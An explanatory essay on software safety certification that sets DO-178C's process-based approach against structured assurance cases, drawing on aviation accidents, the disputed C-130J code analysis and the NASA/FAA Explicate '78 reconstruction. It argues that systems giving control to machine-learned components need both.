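# Why systems that give control to machine-learned components need an assurance case as well as a rigorous development process

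## What do a development process and an assurance case each provide?

Before an airliner, a nuclear reactor or an infusion pump goes into service, someone other than its developer usually has to agree that it is safe enough. In civil aviation, this is a government agency, and the developer gives it a large file of records. If the records show that the plans exist, the reviews took place and the tests passed, and an auditor confirms that the developer followed the relevant standard throughout, is that enough for the system to go into service?

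For decades, aviation certifiers have treated the record of a rigorous development process as good grounds for approving conventional software. Engineers now give control to components that learned their behaviour from data, and it is not obvious that such a record is good grounds for approving them too. The record shows how the work was done, while an assurance case gives a reason to believe that work of this kind makes this particular system safe. Most of the argument for requiring both depends on this difference.

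### Assurance and its evidence

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property, such as safety or security. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) illustrates the need for justification with a puzzle from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two o'clock, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is true and she has a reason for it, but she is right only by luck. An engineer in her position would be at fault for not asking whether the clock was running. Similarly, a system can be safe even if its developer has no justified confidence that it is.

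A development lifecycle is the ordered set of activities that a standard requires a developer to perform and record, from writing requirements to operating the finished system. The rigour required depends on the integrity level, a grade set by how bad a failure would be. For example, software that could cause an aircraft to crash gets a much higher level than software that controls the reading lights.

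The lifecycle produces process evidence, which records how people built and checked the system, such as plans, review minutes, audit reports and logs of who changed what. Product evidence consists of facts about the system itself, such as test results, analyses of the code and years of operating experience. A single document can contain both. The result in a test report is product evidence, while the signature showing that an independent tester ran the test is process evidence.

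### A process-based standard: DO-178C

The standard example is DO-178C, the guidance on software for civil aircraft, which the US standards body RTCA issued in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes it as ED-12C. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces how aviation arrived at it. Certifiers at first treated software as an accessory to mechanical and analogue equipment and relied on statistical testing of components. By the late 1970s, programs had become complex enough that design mistakes were a serious concern. The original DO-178 followed in 1982, and a revision in 1985 set out techniques for orderly development. According to one history that Rushby quotes, people using the 1985 version generally did not understand why its requirements existed.

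DO-178C has no legal force of its own. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which the FAA still lists as active, describes it as an acceptable means of showing compliance with the airworthiness regulations, but not the only one. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), from Europe's aviation safety agency (EASA), describes it the same way but requires any alternative to give an equivalent level of software safety.

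An aircraft's safety assessment assigns each piece of software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. These software levels are aviation's integrity levels. Levels A to D each have a set of objectives, and for some objectives someone independent of the developers must do the check. Level E has no objectives, according to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA. The figures below for levels A to D come from Rushby's 2017 lectures.

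| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, with an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic: could prevent continued safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or a crew too strained to rely on | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

The list of objectives is nearly the same for A and B, and the main difference is who does the checking. The large drop in the number of objectives comes between C and D.

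An objective is something the developer must achieve, and it usually leaves the method open. For example, DO-178C has seven objectives for reviewing the high-level software requirements that engineers develop from the requirements on an aircraft system. The high-level requirements must comply with the system requirements, trace back to them, be accurate and consistent, suit the target computer, be verifiable, and conform to the project's own standards; the algorithms must also be accurate. At level D, as Holloway and Graydon show, only three of the seven apply: compliance, accuracy with consistency, and traceability. DO-178C's objectives cover properties of the finished software as well as properties of the process that produced it, so "process-based" describes the document's emphasis rather than every objective.

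Besides the objectives, DO-178C describes activities that would satisfy them and the evidence that would show that they have been met. An applicant may substitute other activities if the certifier agrees, but under the FAA's circular must satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

The process requires a lot of paperwork, including a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the applicant explains how the planned activities will meet the objectives. Later documents include test cases and procedures, verification results, and trace data that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A Software Accomplishment Summary reports on the work done. The applicant submits a specified part of this material and must provide the rest if the agency asks.

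DO-178C covers only a stretch of the road from purpose to program. Rushby divides confidence in a system into four claims:

1. the requirements express what the customer intends;
2. the assumptions describe the world correctly;
3. the specification satisfies the requirements, given those assumptions;
4. the implementation satisfies the specification, given the same assumptions.

He says DO-178C covers only the last two. Separate guidance, ARP 4754A, covers the development of the aircraft's systems, and the software team takes its requirements from that work.

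DO-178C does not explain why these 71 objectives are enough. Its committees presumably had an argument in mind, and Holloway and Graydon spent much of their study reconstructing one. An applicant who wants to use an alternative method must supply a rationale showing that it meets the safety objectives, but has no published rationale for the existing methods to compare it with.

### What an assurance case adds

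An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case if the property is safety and a security case if the property is security. Its main parts are claims, evidence and warrants. A claim is a statement about the system that the case is meant to justify. Evidence is the set of known facts on which the case is based. A warrant is the reason that particular evidence, or a particular set of lower claims, supports a higher claim. Large cases have several layers of claims, in which narrower claims support broader ones and evidence directly supports the narrowest.

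The practice grew up in industries where single accidents killed many people. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and legislation made such cases compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives about a design and the thinking behind it. In the late 1970s, Britain considered switching to an American type of reactor that relied more on computers, including for emergency shutdown. The engineers working on the safety case had no good way to include computer systems in it. Rushby writes that they solved this by requiring an explicit argument for how the evidence showed that the design met its safety goals.

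In the process industries, the change came through law. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens proposed that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry. Two years later an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and Britain's new safety regulator drafted rules that would have required something close to a safety case from hazardous sites. Offshore oil and gas stayed under an older permit system until 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases built around goals, partly to stop operators from treating safety as a checklist. Within a decade, reportable accidents in the British offshore industry had fallen by more than 75 per cent, but a before-and-after comparison of one industry cannot separate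 the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes operators made after the disaster.

Even when a safety case contained an argument, reviewers struggled to find it. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to extract the argument from the prose. This difficulty led to two notations that are still widely used.

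Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, is a way of drawing an argument as a diagram. It calls a claim a "goal", a warrant a "strategy" and an item of evidence a "solution". Other symbols record assumptions and context, such as the environment in which the claim should hold. Users in industry and universities agreed on a common definition in 2011. Its third version is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British firm Adelard, calls the warrant an "argument". Their diagrams differ mostly in the shapes of the boxes and the direction of the arrows. Rushby sees a larger difference in emphasis, in that CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely on the diagram to convey the structure.

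Neither notation guarantees a good argument. The SCSC defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling" argument. Holloway and Graydon object to such adjectives in a definition, because a case that a reviewer finds unconvincing is still an assurance case. Their usage is more convenient for asking whether assurance cases work.

### A fragment for a braking controller

The following fragment of a safety case shows what a warrant does. It concerns a conventional car brake controller, in which a programmer wrote every instruction. The figures are invented, and the fragment covers only delay, which would be a minor branch of a real safety case.

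- Claim: in every operating mode, the controller issues the braking command within 100 milliseconds of the driver pressing the pedal.
- Warrant: the controller has exactly three modes (start-up, driving and degraded), and the delay in any mode cannot exceed the time taken by the slowest path through that mode's code. A limit on the slowest path in all three modes is therefore a limit for the controller.
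- Evidence: a timing analysis of the slowest path in each mode, with a worst result of 62 milliseconds.
- Evidence: 4,000 pedal presses on the real hardware across the three modes, with a longest measured delay of 48 milliseconds.
- Evidence: version records showing that the program in the car is the one the engineers analysed and tested.

The timing analysis and the pedal tests are product evidence, and the version records are process evidence. The tests also check the analysis, since a single measured delay of 70 milliseconds would have proved it wrong.

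Without the warrant, a reader has three accurate records and must guess why they support a claim about every mode. Stating the warrant lets a reviewer challenge it. For example, a workshop tool might be able to leave the controller in a fourth, diagnostic mode. That possibility is a defeater, meaning a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. If the fourth mode exists, all three records are still true, but the claim may be false. The developer must then analyse the extra mode or show that no car can leave the workshop in it. For a conventional controller, an engineer can usually find out whether such a mode exists by reading the program, because somebody wrote each mode down.

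Even a careful assurance case does not prove its claim. Tests cover only some of the situations a system will meet, and nobody can be certain of having thought of every reason the argument might be wrong. Rushby calls most such arguments inductive, meaning that the evidence strongly suggests the claim but does not guarantee it.

### Machine-learned components with control

Developers create a machine-learned component of a system by fitting its behaviour to data rather than writing instructions for it. They choose a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often many millions of them, and an automatic procedure adjusts these until the function's outputs match a collection of examples, the training data, closely enough. For a pedestrian detector, the training data might be street photographs in which people have marked every pedestrian. The developers hold back other examples, the test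 data, to measure how the component performs on cases that were not used in the fitting.

A machine-learned component has control when its output determines what the system does and no person or other mechanism can be relied on to catch a wrong output before it causes harm. A pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking by itself has control. It would have much less if it only highlighted pedestrians on a screen for an attentive driver, or if a simple independent device limited how hard and how long it could brake. The need for assurance increases with the degree of control.

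### The thesis

The position examined here is that compliance with a rigorous development standard is necessary but not sufficient for assurance of a system that gives control to a machine-learned component. On this view, compliance does not provide the warrant, which is the stated reason why the work done supports the claim that the system is safe or secure.

The FAA allows routes other than DO-178C, so "necessary" is best read as meaning that assurance needs a disciplined, recorded process of comparable rigour, whichever document describes it. Product evidence loses its value without such a process. In the braking fragment, without the version records, the 62 milliseconds might apply to a different program. Rushby makes the same point about testing in general, saying that a test result is worthless if the tested software differs from the software in use.

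A rigorous development process is not sufficient because a certifier could accept every record in the file as true and still lack grounds to conclude that the system is safe. Systems built to a standard can still be safe, as the safety record of airliners shows. Writing down the warrant, the reason the records support the conclusion, does not make it sound, but it gives a reviewer a better chance of catching a bad reason.

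Developers can use the two approaches together. Safety cases commonly list the standards that apply to the system and include evidence that the developer met them, so compliance is one part of the argument's support. DO-178C, in turn, now mentions an assurance case as one technique for presenting the rationale for an alternative method. Rushby proposes that future revisions of such guidance take the form of assurance case templates, which developers would adapt to their own systems. He worries that a case written from scratch for a single system may have no reviewers beyond its developers and the regulator, whereas a whole community examines a standard.

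## Why does following a rigorous process not show that a system is safe?

A certifier who reads a complete set of development records and concludes that the system is safe makes an inference with at least five steps:

1. The developers did the recorded activities well.
2. Those activities removed the faults that matter.
3. The finished software meets its requirements.
4. The requirements are right for the hazards, so a system that meets them is safe.
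5. The system operates in the conditions that its developers assumed.

The records of a software process can show a reviewer a lot about how people did the work. They also provide some evidence about how many faults remain and whether the software meets its requirements, but very little about whether the requirements address the hazards or whether the assumptions about operation will hold.

### Faults that survive the process

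A signature on a review form shows that a review took place, but not how closely the reviewer read. Daniels (2014), in *OpenSSL Bug*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes an aircraft subsystem from the mid-1990s. Its supplier had supposedly developed it to level B of DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation guidance, but the code did not satisfy the design, and the design did not satisfy the requirements. Daniels adds in a later post, *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code. The engineer responsible for checking compliance rejected the software, and another vendor supplied a replacement, but these defects were hard to miss.

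Even careful development leaves faults in software. McDermid and Kelly wrote in 2006 (quoted in Stroud's slides for the firm Adelard) that about one fault per thousand lines of code is world class and fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. At the world-class rate, a program of 300,000 lines would contain about 300 faults. Most would probably be harmless, but the development records would not identify the dangerous ones, because the developer would have fixed any it knew about.

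A program can also pass every test without meeting every requirement. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) gives the example of a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter wraps round to zero, and the next run produces a wrong output. If the testers restart the program every morning, they may never see the failure. A good code review or a mathematical proof covering every possible run might catch it. But a proof can only show that the program meets its written specification, not that the specification is right.

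### Correct software with unsafe requirements

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all flight software failures come from improper requirements and none from programming errors. He places the weak point at the step where engineers turn the requirements on an aircraft system into requirements on software. Developers following DO-178B had to show that the software requirements complied with the system requirements, but unsafe software requirements still got through.

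Daniels and Tudor describe two Airbus A320 accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified, and those requirements contributed to the accident. In September 1993, an A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. The ground spoilers and thrust reversers, which help to slow the aircraft after landing, deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. The requirement was meant to prevent deployment in flight, which would be dangerous, but it delayed braking when the pilots needed it. In July 2007, another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. One of its thrust reversers was out of service, and the pilot pulled only the other engine's lever into reverse. The requirements prevented either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or reverse.

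The best-known case is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed, on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. According to Daniels and Tudor, the MCAS software implemented its requirements correctly, but those requirements made it apply full nose-down trim after an angle sensor failed.

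Accepting MCAS involved three judgements, and the software process covered only the first, that the code did what its requirements specified. If Daniels and Tudor are right, that judgement was correct. The second was the hazard assessment, in which engineers decide how bad it would be for a function to act when it should not. As Rushby explains, US regulations do not allow any single failure to produce a catastrophic condition. One bad sensor could activate MCAS, so the design was acceptable only if an unwanted activation would not be catastrophic. The third judgement, on which the second depended, was that pilots would recognise the unwanted trim and stop it in time with an existing procedure. Boeing had counted on this, but neither crew regained control.

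The 737 MAX accidents show that a design can be fatal even when its software file is complete and accurate. They do not show that an aircraft can crash even when every process is followed. Aviation also has recommended practices for hazard assessment, and a defender of process can fairly object that the failure was in that part of the process. But extending the process to cover hazard assessment leaves a similar gap. The record of a hazard assessment shows that engineers considered what pilots would do and wrote down an answer. Only evidence about pilots can show whether they will behave that way in a cockpit full of alarms.

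Requirements can also be right for one setting and wrong for another. Europe's Ariane 5 rocket reused guidance software from Ariane 4, which flew a different path, and was lost on its first flight in 1996. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss as evidence that a small change in how a system operates can have a catastrophic effect on software behaviour. The development records for the Ariane 4 software were still accurate, but they could not show that the software was safe on Ariane 5.

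### Integrity levels and failure rates

Developing software to a high integrity level does not show that it is safe. This is easy to miss in aviation, because the same categories of failure have both software levels and probabilities attached to them. Under FAA and EASA guidance on aircraft systems, a catastrophic failure condition is acceptable only if it is "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. For hazardous conditions the figure is 10⁻⁷. Because level A is the software level for catastrophic failures, people may wrongly infer that level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

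Rushby derives the billion-hour figure in two ways, neither based on a study of software. The first starts with a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, and none of these 100 conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. The second starts with the record of an earlier generation of aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to system failures. Dividing the resulting rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour among 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹ again. Both calculations produce a target for the aircraft's designers, but they don't show whether the activities required at level A would achieve it.

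DO-178C rejects the inference from a rigorous process to a safe system. Daniels and Tudor quote its warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". The mailing-list thread *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* quotes a passage from the 1992 edition, DO-178B. The committee behind that edition examined methods for estimating the probability of errors remaining after verification, hoping to set numerical requirements, but concluded that it could not place enough confidence in the results.

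IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets for failure rates but does not derive software's failure rate from how it was developed. Its highest safety integrity level, SIL 4, corresponds to a probability of dangerous failure between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for functions in continuous use. This target applies to a complete safety function. For the software inside it, the standard recommends development techniques, with more techniques and stronger recommendations at higher levels, but does not calculate how many failures they prevent. An annex does link software to failure rates, but it uses operating history to do so. By the figures that Daniels and Tudor reproduce, software would need three billion hours of operation without failure to qualify for SIL 4 at 95 per cent confidence.

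Daniels and Tudor also object to that approach. The calculation behind it assumes that each run is like a coin toss, with the same chance of failure every time. Software that stores information between runs or depends on a changing environment often violates this assumption, though they accept that it may hold in special cases, such as a simple interlock with no memory. Others, including Ladkin and Littlewood, reply that a fault always produces the same failure in the same circumstances, but nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, and this uncertainty justifies using probability. The dispute affects how much operating experience can show about reliability, but neither side claims that a failure rate can be inferred from an integrity level.

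Higher levels plausibly make software safer by some unknown amount, but researchers have complained for decades about how little evidence there is for this. Fenton and Neil (1998), in *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, pointed out that many standards recommend or mandate technologies that nobody has shown to be effective. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, examined whether risk really varies with level, questioned some of the assumptions behind such standards, and discussed using evidence about the product instead. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the defect rate achieved at level A, on any difference between the five levels, or on the effect of any single objective.

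Rushby considers the best attempt at a bridge, which comes from work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. The idea is that more evidence of correctness makes it more likely that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software does not fail, so:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, given imperfect)

This is a simplification, as Rushby says, and it applies most directly to systems that act on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and typically require enough random testing to show that the second is below 10⁻³. Aviation instead assumes that imperfect software will fail, which sets the second factor to 1, so the development process has to make imperfection extremely unlikely.

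Rushby doubts that the absence of crashes shows that level A software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, which would mean the process leaves only about a one-in-a-billion chance of imperfection. There have been several incidents involving software, and one event classed as an accident because people were seriously hurt. The software involved had flown far fewer than 10⁹ hours, so he thinks the true rate for recent software may be around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Aircraft software is also tested extensively as part of the whole aircraft, though developers take no credit for this under DO-178B. If that testing brings the chance that imperfect software fails below 10⁻³, level A might leave a probability of imperfection of about 10⁻⁴. These are rough guesses, but that probability is 100,000 times the one in a billion from the naive reading of level A, and a certifier could not tell from a compliance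 record which is closer to the truth.

### The C-130J software

One of the few attempts to directly measure software developed to a certification standard involved the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft built by Lockheed. The aircraft was going through FAA certification, so its suppliers were developing the software to DO-178B. Britain's Ministry of Defence, the launch customer, also required static analysis, which examines code without running it. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems did this analysis in 1995 and 1996, covering only software assigned to levels A and B.

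*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) gives a fuller account of results that German and Mooney presented in 2001. The systems ranged from flight and engine control to anti-skid brakes, and from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. About 1 per cent of the anomalies, meaning anything the analysts recorded as wrong, had safety implications.

| Language | Worst | Average | Best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
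| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (generated automatically) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (generated automatically) |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

*Anomalies per thousand lines of code, as reported by German. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada designed to make programs easier to analyse and prove correct.*

German also found that the anomaly rates of level A and level B code did not differ significantly, and critics of integrity levels have relied on this finding most. Level A requires an especially demanding form of test coverage that level B does not, so German concluded that even very extensive testing does not remove the anomalies that static analysis finds. If this is right, the extra effort at the highest level produced no improvement that the analysts could detect.

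Daniels was one of the team leaders at Lloyd's Register, and he disputes the conclusion. He says that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts received it, because the schedule was tight. The analysts also counted everything, from defects that could bring down the aircraft to spelling mistakes in documents. The worst C program in the table, with one anomaly for every two lines, was the rejected subsystem described earlier. Amey (2004), whose employer Praxis sold SPARK tools, had summarised the same work as covering code "already cleared" to level A or B. When Daniels gave his version on the mailing list, the software engineer Martyn Thomas replied that the article had misled him. Daniels says he tried to contact German and got no response. His account is one participant's recollection, some of it more than 20 years after the event, but it is specific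 and he was in a position to know. (His own paper on DO-178B, from the same year as his first post, repeats the finding about levels A and B without this caveat.)

If Daniels is right, much of the final testing and independent checking that separates the two levels had not happened yet, so comparing them is nearly worthless as evidence about the process. Even with fully verified software, the comparison would have been narrow, because levels A and B have nearly the same objectives. Finding no difference between A and B would not show whether either is much better than D.

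The comparison between languages is only slightly more reliable. The SPARK figure comes from a single program. Daniels recalls that anomaly rates differed more between vendors than between languages, and the best C programs did better than the worst Ada programs. One aircraft programme from the 1990s is too little evidence to generalise about software developed under DO-178B, let alone about process standards in general. The C-130J data do not show whether integrity levels work.

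Daniels has proposed a more informative experiment. One team would verify an existing open-source program to level D. A second team would verify the same program to level C, then do the extra work for level B, and then for level A. Comparing the results would show how many defects each increment of effort finds. The experiment would still measure defects rather than failures in service, but it would test the assumption on which the graded scheme depends.

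### The defence of process

The strongest argument for process standards is that aircraft with software developed under them hardly ever crash because of the software. Daniels and Tudor count 27,012 commercial jets in service, and no passenger flight has ended in the loss of the aircraft because software developed to DO-178B or DO-178C failed to implement its requirements correctly. They argue that nearly 30 years of experience have shown that meeting the standards' objectives is enough to deal with the software part of certification. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that approving software on grounds other than a demonstrated failure rate fell far short of the assurance needed. Daniels and Tudor reply that this worry was reasonable before the record existed but is much less reasonable now. Software has also made flying safer. Rushby credits the largest recent improvement in aircraft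 safety to warning systems, possible only with software, that stop disoriented pilots from flying into the ground. Such crashes used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

The defenders' other argument is that discipline during development can prevent faults that testing would be unlikely to find. Ladkin (2005) describes a study by Edward Adams of design errors that customers reported in IBM software between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each be expected to cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. No realistic amount of random testing would find most of these. A reviewer can find such a fault by reading the code, without waiting for the rare input that triggers it, and a programmer can avoid introducing it by following a rule against the risky construction. German reports that reading the code found about 60 per cent of all anomalies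 in the aircraft software his article covers. Adams's data show that there are many faults of this kind but not what share of them a DO-178C process removes, though at least some of the activities in that process are of the right type.

The civil aviation record is evidence worth taking seriously, but it supports a narrower conclusion than "compliance makes aircraft safe". Daniels and Tudor word their claim to exclude accidents caused by bad requirements, and they count the 737 MAX accidents among these. Pilots, maintenance, regulators and cautious manufacturers also contributed to the record, and no comparable fleet flew without DO-178B. Daniels mentions a Boeing 777 that was upset near Perth when its flight data unit failed. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally, so the event does not count against the software in a tally of crashes. He worries that aviation has depended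 on its automation less than people suppose.

In 2015, Rushby raised a further problem with using the record to approve something new. The record describes past systems and methods, so its relevance becomes unclear when either changes. Daniels, who thinks DO-178B works extremely well, makes the related point that nobody knows which parts of the process are responsible for the good results, so an effort to cut costs could remove one that matters.

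### What "necessary" and "not sufficient" rest on

A single case in which the software met its requirements and the system was still unsafe is enough to show that compliance is not sufficient for safety. Daniels and Tudor, who defend DO-178C, describe the Warsaw, São Paulo and 737 MAX accidents as such cases. This conclusion does not depend on the C-130J analysis. It would hold even if level A software were shown to implement its requirements almost perfectly, because the requirements themselves can be dangerous.

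It is harder to establish that a rigorous process is necessary. The aviation record is consistent with that claim, but every aircraft in it had a rigorous process, so we cannot tell from it what would have happened without one. A better argument is that the evidence for safety depends on the process. Test results need the version records discussed in the braking example, and they also need traceable requirements, because without those nobody can tell what a passed test was supposed to show. A developer who relies on testing alone also has little chance of finding the rare faults Adams described. These reasons support requiring some kind of disciplined process, but they do not establish that all 71 objectives of DO-178C are needed, and nobody can say from the public evidence which of them could be dropped.

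## What unstated argument makes process standards work for conventional software?

The committees behind DO-178C never published a full account of why they included each objective, which is one reason nobody can say which ones a developer could safely drop. Rushby thinks an argument existed all the same. He says every kind of certification rests on claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. For aircraft software, regulations supply the claims and the standard lists the evidence, but the argument is missing from both.

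He suggests that the committee members work out the argument among themselves. When they debate whether to require a certain kind of test, they are in effect building a generic safety case, meant to hold for every system of a certain class. They then publish the list of evidence, generally without writing out the argument or keeping a record of it.

A developer who follows such a list benefits from other people's experience. Rushby describes this as a solid floor, because systems built to the standard are very likely to be adequately safe. But a generic case can fit a particular system badly, requiring too much work in some places and too little scrutiny in others. Too little scrutiny is the more dangerous error, and it is easy to miss because the certifier only has to check that the evidence satisfies the standard.

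### Why this suits airliners

Passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart. An argument that held for the last generation therefore probably holds for most of the next, and even a slow committee has time to update the standard. The group that revised DO-178B into DO-178C met from March 2005 to November 2011. Investigators also study every accident and incident, and committees use the findings in later standards. Rushby contrasts aircraft with medical devices, which vary so much that a single list of objectives might not suit them.

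The generic case depends partly on the people who apply the standard. Few companies develop aircraft systems, and most have long experience and a culture of safety, so Rushby expects them to follow a standard's purpose rather than its letter. Boeing and Airbus have worked closely with their suppliers. Engineers approved by the FAA but employed by the companies do much of the agency's oversight, and they may know a system better than an outsider would. A developer could meet every objective in DO-178B without these conditions, and in 2011 Rushby worried that outsourcing was weakening them. Work was going to firms with no tradition of safety, outside consultants were doing the compliance checks, and the aircraft makers were monitoring their subcontractors less closely.

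Methods of writing and checking software also change much faster than aircraft do, and a new method has to satisfy the often unstated "intent" of any objective it is used for. Rushby's example is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a level A objective that measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in a program. Suppose a line of code deploys the spoilers if the wheels are loaded and the lever is armed. Testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the wheels are loaded, and one in which only the lever is armed. Together, these cases show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

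Rushby finds two purposes in the MC/DC objective besides the obvious one of thorough testing. Testers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure coverage on the code. If a requirement said only that the spoilers should deploy after landing, nobody could derive the three tests from it, so the objective forces engineers to write requirements with nearly as much branching detail as the code. It also exposes code that no requirement leads to, which can cause trouble if an unforeseen situation activates it. A developer who replaced MC/DC testing with an equally thorough method might lose both benefits without noticing.

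### Reconstructing the argument

In September 2012, NASA and the FAA began a project, later named Explicate '78, to write down the assurance case implicit in DO-178C. The MITRE Corporation had earlier tried something similar with DO-178B by turning its chapters into claims. MITRE's top claim was only that developers had taken the document's considerations into account, which gives no reason to think the software is safe.

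Holloway and Graydon wanted to reconstruct the reasoning behind DO-178C's chapters. They decided to use the document's own words where they could, to speculate as little as possible, and to finish the reconstruction before judging it. They also consulted the companion volume, which contains 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. Where neither document gave a reason for a step, they wrote what they call a trivial warrant, which merely asserts that the listed items are sufficient.

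They separated the main argument, about whether the software is correct, from a confidence argument about whether the evidence is good enough to believe. Holloway, in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an early paper from the project, illustrates the difference with statement coverage, the objective that tests should execute every statement in the program. Software can be correct even if the tests skip a statement, but people have better grounds for believing it is correct if the tests skip none. He provisionally sorted the 71 level A objectives, assigning 21 to the main argument, 36 to the confidence argument and 14 to context.

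The main argument for level D, the lowest level with any objectives, runs as follows:

1. The system requirements that engineers have allocated to the software are valid and sufficient. (This is an assumption.)
2. The high-level software requirements are a satisfactory refinement of those system requirements, meaning a more detailed version that preserves what they demand.
3. The executable code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.
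4. The software is therefore correct with respect to its requirements.
5. Because the requirements include everything that safety demands of the software, the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety for level D.

Steps 2 and 3 are both needed. Suppose a system requirement says that a brake controller must respond within 100 milliseconds in every mode, and the engineers forget the degraded mode when they write the high-level requirements. The code could then satisfy every high-level requirement, and the controller could still respond too late in degraded mode.

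Steps 2 and 3 both have trivial warrants. Step 2 rests on the three objectives for high-level requirements that apply at level D. One of these is that the requirements must be accurate. DO-178C does not define "accurate", so Holloway and Graydon had to assume that the people involved share a definition. Step 3 rests on five claims. The code must comply with the high-level requirements, remain robust with respect to them, and be compatible with the computer it will run on. Any partitions that keep one piece of software from interfering with another must be sound, and any separate files of settings must be correct and complete.

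The confidence argument covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certifier. The purposes of these activities are easier to see. Without problem reporting, for example, someone could find a fault and then lose track of it. A developer who did not control the compiler might be unable to rebuild the same program from the same source code.

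At level C, DO-178C adds objectives for low-level requirements, from which programmers write the code. Holloway and Graydon first put these objectives in the main argument and later moved them to the confidence argument, with the agreement of several DO-178C experts. Level A adds nothing to the main argument for level B, since all the differences between the two concern confidence. This suggests that the extra work at level A gives people more reason to believe the same claim, that the software is correct. That fits Rushby's idea that evidence of correctness makes perfection more likely, although the reconstruction does not estimate how much more likely.

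The reconstruction seems faithful to the document. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed early versions in detail, and nobody at the public presentations expressed strong doubts about its overall fidelity. Holloway and Graydon do not claim that it is the only possible reconstruction, or necessarily the best.

### The six observations

Once the argument was on paper, Holloway and Graydon assessed it and made six observations.

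Holloway and Graydon's first point was that the argument in DO-178C depends on a separate safety process. Its conclusion is partly about safety, but its premises are entirely about correctness, and in general it is a mistake to infer safety from correctness. The inference works in aviation because the safety process is supposed to ensure that the requirements include everything necessary for safety. The software team must also report any derived requirements so that safety assessors can examine their effects. These are requirements that arise during software development and don't trace directly to a system requirement. Holloway and Graydon say this dependence is so well hidden in the text that some of DO-178C's critics seem unaware of it.

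The safety process also sets the software level. If assessors wrongly gave level D to software that could cause a crash, its developers could meet all 26 objectives for that level and still be more likely to miss a critical error than if they had worked to level A. Holloway and Graydon wonder how long the two processes can stay separate as more of an aircraft's functions move into software.

The argument also depends on correct system requirements, which engineers develop outside DO-178C. If those requirements ignore a known hazard, a developer who follows the guidance may correctly implement bad requirements. Daniels and Tudor describe the A320 and 737 MAX accidents this way. According to Holloway and Graydon, people who work on aircraft software understand this dependence well, but people in other industries may not. In some industries, software developers normally write their own requirements,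 and adopting DO-178C on its own would serve those industries poorly.

The third concerns the documents cited as evidence. DO-178C lists six characteristics they should have, including being complete and modifiable, but no objective directly requires developers to show that the software requirements are complete or modifiable. The glossary suggests that configuration management should verify completeness, yet none of the configuration management objectives covers this. Some assessors may demand this evidence anyway, which might explain why developers report such different amounts of effort to gain approval.

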